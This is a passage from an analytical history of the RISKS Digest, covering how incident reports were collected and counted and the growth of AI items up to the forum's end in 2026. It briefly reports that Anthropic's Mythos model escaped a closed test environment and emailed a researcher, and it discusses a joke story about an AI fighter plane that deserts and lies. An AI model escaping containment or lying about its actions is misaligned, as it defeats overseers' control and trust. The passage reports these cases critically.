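*Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) later used newspapers and magazines on a much larger scale. The researchers tested eight words, including "bug" and "error", and found that only "glitch" usually referred to software. They retrieved 386,381 English-language articles containing it, published between January 1980 and July 2012. A program compared the wording of articles that appeared within a week of each other and grouped them into 58,577 stories. The researchers then read every story with six or more articles and a random sample of the rest,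 6,705 stories in total. They judged that 3,977 concerned software problems. Forty-seven of those stories reported deaths, at least 1,691 in all.

From this they estimated that the press had reported about 15,000 deaths blamed partly on software, which is probably too high. To allow for the stories they had not read, they in effect multiplied the 1,691 deaths by about nine, which assumes that the unread stories reported as many deaths on average as the others. But plane crashes made up most of the cases with more than 50 deaths, and such crashes would rarely have received fewer than six articles, so the researchers had probably already read about nearly all of them.

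Press attention was also a poor guide to harm. Only one of the 100 most heavily reported stories involved deaths, while 13 were about electronic voting and 12 about delayed space missions. After 2000, the number of stories from North America fell from several hundred a month to about 100. Ko and colleagues suggested that software might have improved, journalists might have lost interest in glitches, or private organisations might have become better at hiding them. The news archives alone cannot show which explanation is right.

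Wiesche, Keskinov and colleagues (2013), in *Classifying Information Systems Risks*, studied the RISKS archive, which they described as the largest and oldest public collection of risks. Using text mining, in which a program looks for patterns in a large body of writing, they found that some types of risk tend to recur and that risks had become more interconnected. The first finding is easy to accept because it requires only that similar failures happened more than once. The second is less certain because Neumann selected the items throughout and had a strong interest in how the parts of a system affect each other. A rise in reports on that theme might partly reflect what he and his contributors were looking for.

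### Why a count gives no failure rate

The number of reports in an archive depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

RISKS supplied only the number of reported failures, which can't show by itself whether a machine is getting safer or more dangerous. Suppose readers report 20 failures of a hospital machine in one year and 40 the next, while the number of treatments rises from 1 million to 4 million. If they report every failure, the rate has fallen from 20 per million treatments to 10. But if they report half of the failures in the first year and only a tenth in the second, there were 40 failures in the first year and 400 in the second, and the rate has risen from 40 per million to 100.

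Even with a correct rate, the hospital would need to know how patients fared under the older treatment before it could decide whether to use the machine. McCarthy had accused the forum of neglecting this comparison. Road safety researchers have better data. The US government records every fatal crash, about 40,000 a year, so researchers can compare the risks of different vehicles. Computing has never had such records, and databases of AI incidents later had the same problem.

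Raymond Turney, a reader, wrote two letters for the tenth-anniversary issue. In the first, he said that nobody yet had the data to reach accurate conclusions about computer-related risk. In the second, he still argued that computers contributed little to the overall danger of medical treatment, and admitted that he was "merely assuming" that the few deaths and injuries reported in RISKS were a realistic sample. That assumption was doubtful after the Therac-25 case, in which regulators had missed an overdose for months.

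### What reached the digest

Many failures never became public. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that computer failures come to light only when they are of general interest. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) draws on interviews with eight safety experts. One of them thought there were probably many more hidden software-related incidents than known ones.

Even failures that became public reached the digest only if somebody sent them in, and the early contributors were not a cross-section of the profession. According to jonjacky, a commenter on Hacker News, many belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed partly in response to SDI. Neumann expected complaints that the forum was one-sided, and told readers in RISKS 1.2 that if this bothered them, they "must help to restore the balance". His 2002 index still stressed problems over solutions,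 on the grounds that people learn from failures.

Contributors also relied heavily on the press. In the issue of 12 April 2026, RISKS Digest (2026) 34.91, twelve of the thirteen items passed on news coverage. Some reached RISKS indirectly. For example, Bloomberg reported that a jury had found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, ACM TechNews summarised the report, and RISKS reprinted the summary. Three of the items concerned the same AI model, so a count of items would overstate the number of events. Another item reported that Apple was running short of chips because a laptop had sold so well, which isn't really a computer failure. An earlier issue, RISKS Digest (2024) 34.25, carried an item from the website ZeroHedge about the side effects of Covid vaccines.

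The remaining item in the April 2026 issue was a joke. Vassilis Prevelakis, of the Technical University of Braunschweig, sent in a fake news story about an AI-controlled fighter plane that fled combat and then lied about its reasons. The manufacturer was called Avril Systèmes (*avril* is French for April), the story was dated 1 April, and the expert quoted in it was a Dr. S. Calvin, presumably named after the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories. Prevelakis signed it with his real name and address, and Neumann added no note saying it was invented.

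The item just above it was a BBC report that at least a hundred driverless taxis had stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. The report was true, but Jim Geissman, who sent it in, had put "APRIL FOOLS DAY???" at the top. Anyone who searched the archive for signs of a hoax would therefore have been more likely to discard this report than the false one.

The "jealous computer" in the forum's first issue is harder to classify. SEN had reported that a Chinese engineer's old computer electrocuted him out of jealousy after he built a new one. Bob Carter called this a tabloid joke that had no place in a serious list. Neumann replied that only the jealousy was absurd, and that an engineer did appear to have been electrocuted, which made it "an interesting case of computer-related disaster". Someone counting deaths would have to decide whether to include the man, and the headline doesn't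 give a reliable account of how he died.

### What a single case can show

One true case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. A single confirmed overdose refuted AECL's assurances about the Therac-25, however many treatments had gone well. A case with enough detail can also show how the failure happened. When Garfinkel asked Neumann for his favourite case, Neumann chose the ARPANET collapse of 1980, in which one node contaminated its neighbours until every node ran out of memory. He called it "a marvelous example" because it showed how one simple problem can spread. A network designer can check for that weakness without knowing how often networks collapse. Denning wrote in the anniversary issue that RISKS gave designers a solid base of information about what can go wrong, but he did not name a design that had changed because of RISKS.

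Jokes and errors do more damage to an argument from a single case than to a count. One made-up story about a fighter plane would barely change a total of thousands of reports, but it would be worthless as proof that an AI pilot can desert and lie about it. An argument from a single case needs a source that somebody has checked, and many items in RISKS were only a few lines copied from a newspaper.

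Turney's other example, from the railways, shows the use and the limits of such an argument. In the nineteenth century, derailments trapped passengers in wooden carriages, and the oil lamps set the wreckage on fire. By about 1910, steel carriages and electric light had largely ended these deaths. Operator error had caused most of the crashes, but engineers could work out from the wrecks which conditions turned a crash into a fire, and the remedy was to remove them. But replacing every wooden carriage was expensive, and the railway companies were unhappy about paying for it. To decide whether new carriages would save more lives than spending the same money on better track, they would have needed to know how often each kind of accident happened.

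Turney suggested setting priorities without those figures, by asking who already had a reason to fix each problem. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators wanted to prevent plane crashes and investigated them thoroughly. Nobody had a similar interest in preventing the loss of privacy. That loss came from computers working as their designers intended, so better engineering would only make it worse. He therefore thought computer scientists should work on privacy first.

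## Artificial intelligence in the digest, and the end of publication, 1985 to 2026

AI came up in the forum's second issue, RISKS 1.2, when Neumann printed a letter from Art Smith, a reader at the University of Delaware. Smith asked who should take the blame when a program that helps doctors with diagnosis gives wrong advice. If it was the doctor, he wrote, "then who would use such a program!?!?" If it was the program's authors, nobody would write one, and if it was the publisher, nobody would sell one. He expected that somebody would have to settle this before the programs came into general use.

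RISKS 1.3 followed two days later. Neumann's summary of the first volume lists an item in that issue headed "Medical KBES -- Some AI systems may need FDA approval". A KBES, or knowledge-based expert system, was a program that applied rules drawn from human specialists.

The FDA did become involved, and by February 2026 it had approved more than 1,350 medical devices that use AI, according to an item by William Yurcik in RISKS Digest (2026) 34.90. Smith's forecast was wrong, because these devices came into use while people were still arguing in court about the injuries they may have caused. Approval has not settled whether the devices are safe. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the agency judges neural networks with billions of parameters using procedures from 1976 that suit catheters and leg braces.

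Forty years after Smith's letter, readers were still proposing answers to it. In RISKS Digest (2025) 34.81, Lauren Weinstein, a frequent contributor, wrote that companies should be fully responsible for the errors of AI systems that call themselves "I". In the same issue he reported on the case of a teenager who had killed himself with ChatGPT's assistance. OpenAI had argued that the teenager broke the terms of service by getting past the safeguards. OpenAI was blaming the user, whom Smith had not included in his list of people to blame.

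Most early discussion of AI in the forum was about whether it could do what its supporters promised. Jim Horning wrote in RISKS 1.2 that the SDI computing panel did not expect AI, automatic programming and program verification together to produce the software for missile defence. Neumann was ruder in the same issue, writing that anyone who believed an AI routine could write "many million lines of correct code" might as well believe in the jealous computer.

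### Counting the AI items

The contents lists give a rough measure of how much AI coverage grew. One workable rule counts an item if its main subject is an AI system, the people who make or use one, or a self-driving vehicle. This excludes the subscription notice that closes each issue, as well as neighbouring subjects such as AI data centres, social media feeds and remote-controlled robots.

For 1985, the summary of the first volume covers every issue. The later figures come from seven issues: RISKS Digest (2021) 32.85 and 32.95, RISKS Digest (2020) 31.89, the November 2025 issue, RISKS Digest (2026) 34.85, and 34.90 and 34.91 from March and April 2026.

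| Issue | Sent | Items listed | AI items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.32 | August to December 1985 | about 165 | 2 | 1% |
| 31.89 | 27 May 2020 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| 32.85 | 1 September 2021 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 32.95 | 14 December 2021 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| 34.81 | 28 November 2025 | 31 | 13 | 42% |
| 34.85 | 28 January 2026 | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| 34.90 | 18 March 2026 | 24 | 14 | 58% |
| 34.91 | 12 April 2026 | 13 | 8 | 62% |

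AI accounts for 5 of the 39 items in the issues from 2020 and 2021, and for 51 of the 101 in the four most recent issues. These seven issues are a small sample of the hundreds published in those years, and about half the items in the 2020 issue, which came out early in the pandemic, concerned Covid. But the difference is too large for a few doubtful cases to explain. Counting the items about data centres and remote-controlled robots would raise the 2026 figures further.

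A count based on headings can be too high or too low. The first issue had an item on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop machine intelligence, under a heading that does not mention AI. The final issue's contents list omitted a story about North Korean hackers, so a count of the text itself gives 8 of 14. Two items in 34.85 concern the same mistake by Microsoft's Copilot.

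The digest was also shrinking as AI took up a larger share of it. *The RISKS Forum Mailing List*, an archive on the website SecLists, shows 87 posts for 2020 and 23 for 2025. A few people chose much of what remained. Weinstein alone sent 5 of the 24 items in issue 34.90, including three about AI.

### Harms, warnings and opinions

Only about five of the 22 AI items in the March and April 2026 issues report that an AI system injured, wronged or obstructed somebody, and some of those are based on allegations. The others are mostly warnings, opinion, and news about companies and governments, plus the April Fools' story about the fighter plane.

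The clearest harm was to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother. RISKS Digest 34.90 reprinted part of a *Guardian* story about her. Facial recognition software linked her to a bank fraud that police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent nearly six months in jail, almost four of them in Tennessee without bail, awaiting extradition to a state she said she had never visited.

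A false match is an ordinary error for such software. If a program wrongly matches one face in a million and the police search ten million photographs, about ten innocent people will match, whether or not the culprit is in the collection. A match can be a reason to look for other evidence, but it is poor grounds for an arrest by itself. Bob Gezelter, a consultant, made this general point in the same issue about a school district near Chicago. The district had refused to enrol a girl because licence plate readers recorded her mother's car in the city overnight during July and August. The mother said she had lent the car to a relative. Gezelter wrote that the officials had confused "correct" with "often correct".

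Yurcik's item on medical devices is harder to weigh. It lists 182 recalls, about 43 percent of them less than a year after the device came into use. According to lawsuits, surgeons were using TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus operations, when one patient suffered a puncture at the base of the skull and two others had strokes after injuries to an artery. A Medtronic heart monitor failed at least 16 times to recognise serious irregularities. But the item does not give the number of devices behind the 182 recalls, the number of patients treated, or the recall rate for similar devices without AI. Sinus surgery also injured people before AI, so the plaintiffs must show that the software contributed to these injuries. McCarthy's old complaint applies here too, because nobody sent in a count of the heart problems the monitors detected.

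Police reported no injuries from the robotaxis that stopped in traffic in Wuhan, although one video appeared to show a collision on a highway. Jim Geissman titled his item "Single point of failure for hundreds of cars?" So many cars stopping together probably had a shared cause, as the failures of AT&T's switches did, but the police had said only that there was a "system malfunction".

The January issue had better examples of people and AI systems failing together. Police in England's West Midlands used Copilot while preparing intelligence for a decision on whether to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Copilot invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, the police put it in their report, and the chief constable later gave Parliament wrong information about it. Peter Campbell, who wrote one of the two items on the affair in RISKS Digest 34.85,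 thought the invented match had not decided the ban by itself, and was more concerned that nobody in the process had caught the error.

Another item in that issue described a mistake at the US immigration agency ICE. An AI tool was supposed to find recruits with police experience, who needed only four weeks of online training instead of eight weeks in person. It picked people with the word "officer" on their résumés, including compliance officers and people who hoped to become ICE officers. A simple keyword search could have made the same mistake, which a clerk could have caught by checking a list of previous employers.

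Many of the warnings were about software. In 2021, RISKS 32.85 reported a study of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which nearly 40 percent of its suggestions had security flaws. By April 2026 the main worry was volume, because AI could now write the millions of lines of code that Neumann had joked about in 1985. A *New York Times* story in RISKS 34.91 described a financial company that began using the AI coding tool Cursor and went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000. A million lines were waiting for review. The figures came from the head of a security start-up that was working with the company, and she did not report that any of the unreviewed code had failed.

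Three more items in that issue were about Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools, and the US Treasury secretary warned the heads of several large banks about the danger to customer data. The flaws predated the model, and none of the three items reported an attack that used it. The nearest thing to an incident happened during Anthropic's own testing, when Mythos got out of a closed environment and emailed a researcher.

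Some opinion pieces were very short. In March, Weinstein argued in two sentences that society might have to treat some uses of generative AI as it treats nuclear weapons. His piece counts as one AI item, as does the item about Lipps's six months in jail.

### Two columns against trusting AI

Neumann had more room for argument in Inside Risks, for which he oversaw more than 250 columns, according to the ACM obituary quoted in *RIP PGN (1932-2026) (Multics, RISKS)* (2026). In October 2017, Inside Risks ran a column by David Parnas, *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Parnas preferred algorithms that engineers can verify to heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. He thought demonstrations of AI misled people because the demonstrator could avoid the situations in which it failed. He wanted researchers to ask, for instance, whether a computer can safely control the speed of a car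 that is following another, instead of whether machines can think. He considered devices that use heuristics to look intelligent an unacceptable risk. He had made much the same argument about SDI.

Neumann's June 2022 column, *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness*, reached a similar conclusion from his view that safety is a property of the whole system. He judged the use of AI in life-critical systems to be very risky. A good AI component cannot make a system safe if the underlying hardware and operating system are untrustworthy, and a component whose behaviour nobody can fully specify makes the whole system harder to assess.

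AI has since spread into the uses Neumann's column warned about. ChatGPT appeared five months after the column, and by 2026 AI was in operating theatres, heart monitors and taxis. The 2026 incidents support the warning that these uses can fail, but they do not show that the older methods would have done less harm. A heuristic that misses fewer heart problems than a doctor may be worth using even if nobody can verify it.

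Mythos raises a more interesting difficulty for Parnas's position. It found a flaw in OpenBSD that human programmers had overlooked for 27 years, even though they wrote the system with unusual attention to security. Conventional software is therefore a less trustworthy alternative than his argument needs. But Parnas could reply that heuristics are well suited to finding flaws, because a programmer can check a false report and easily discard it. A surgeon who follows a wrong position on a screen may not be able to check it first. The important question about an AI system is probably whether somebody can check its answer before acting on it, and the backlog of unreviewed code suggests that people may not keep up even where checking is possible.

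### Databases of AI incidents

By the time AI filled half of RISKS, other collections were recording AI failures more systematically. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, opened the AI Incident Database to the public in 2020. In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a monitor of AI incidents.

An event belongs in the AI Incident Database if somebody alleges that an AI system was involved in harm or near harm. Anyone can submit a report. Human editors decide which reports to accept and group those about the same event under one entry, so the two Copilot items would count once. The OECD monitor relies mainly on software that gathers and sorts news stories, which makes it faster and larger but means it can repeat the press's errors. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm was plausible.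 Lipps's arrest would be an incident, and the warnings about Mythos would be hazards. Neither collection would include Weinstein's comparison with nuclear weapons or Smith's letter of 1985.

Both collections also sort their entries by categories such as the kind of harm and the industry. RISKS had a heading for each item and a separate index by Neumann, who included whatever he found relevant. The databases are clearly better for counting events, although they too miss those that nobody reports.

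RISKS was better at handling reports that were wrong or disputed. In 32.85, for example, Lindsay Marshall and John Levine corrected a story from the previous issue that Britain was about to abolish landline telephones. Readers of the AI Incident Database can send its editors corrections or further reports, but neither collection has anything like the exchange in which Lin got Moore to recalculate his figures for SDI. By the end, RISKS had little such discussion either. The issues of November 2025 and January 2026 contained five replies to earlier items in total, and those of March and April contained none.

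### The end of publication

RISKS 34.91 went out on 12 April 2026, and its heading described Neumann, as usual, as "founder and still moderator". He died in May at the age of 93. *In Memoriam* (Spafford and Garfinkel, 2026) gives the date as 17 May and the cause as complications of a fall, while the list's notice to subscribers gives 16 May. The *New York Times* obituary, as quoted in a mailing-list post, put the total number of RISKS issues at 3,195.

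Many readers had to find out for themselves. Kevin (2026), in *Risks Digest*, told a system safety mailing list on 17 June that he had just read the news on Usenet. Subscribers received the official notice on 25 August, with an apology for the delay. It announced that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was "exploring possible paths forward for the RISKS community", but it did not name a new moderator or give a date. The notice is the latest message in the SecLists archive.

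The digest's main online archive, which Marshall runs at Newcastle University, carried a more doubtful notice. In the text quoted by dredmorbius, a commenter on Hacker News, the maintainer promises to keep the site up for as long as he can but does not know whether there will be any new RISKS material anywhere. dredmorbius added that a project can die with its founder if he has not built a broader foundation for it, and that this risk was foreseeable. Neumann had spent decades warning about systems that depend on a single part, but the forum had no second moderator ready to take over. Copies of the back issues exist at Newcastle, SRI, MIT and SecLists.
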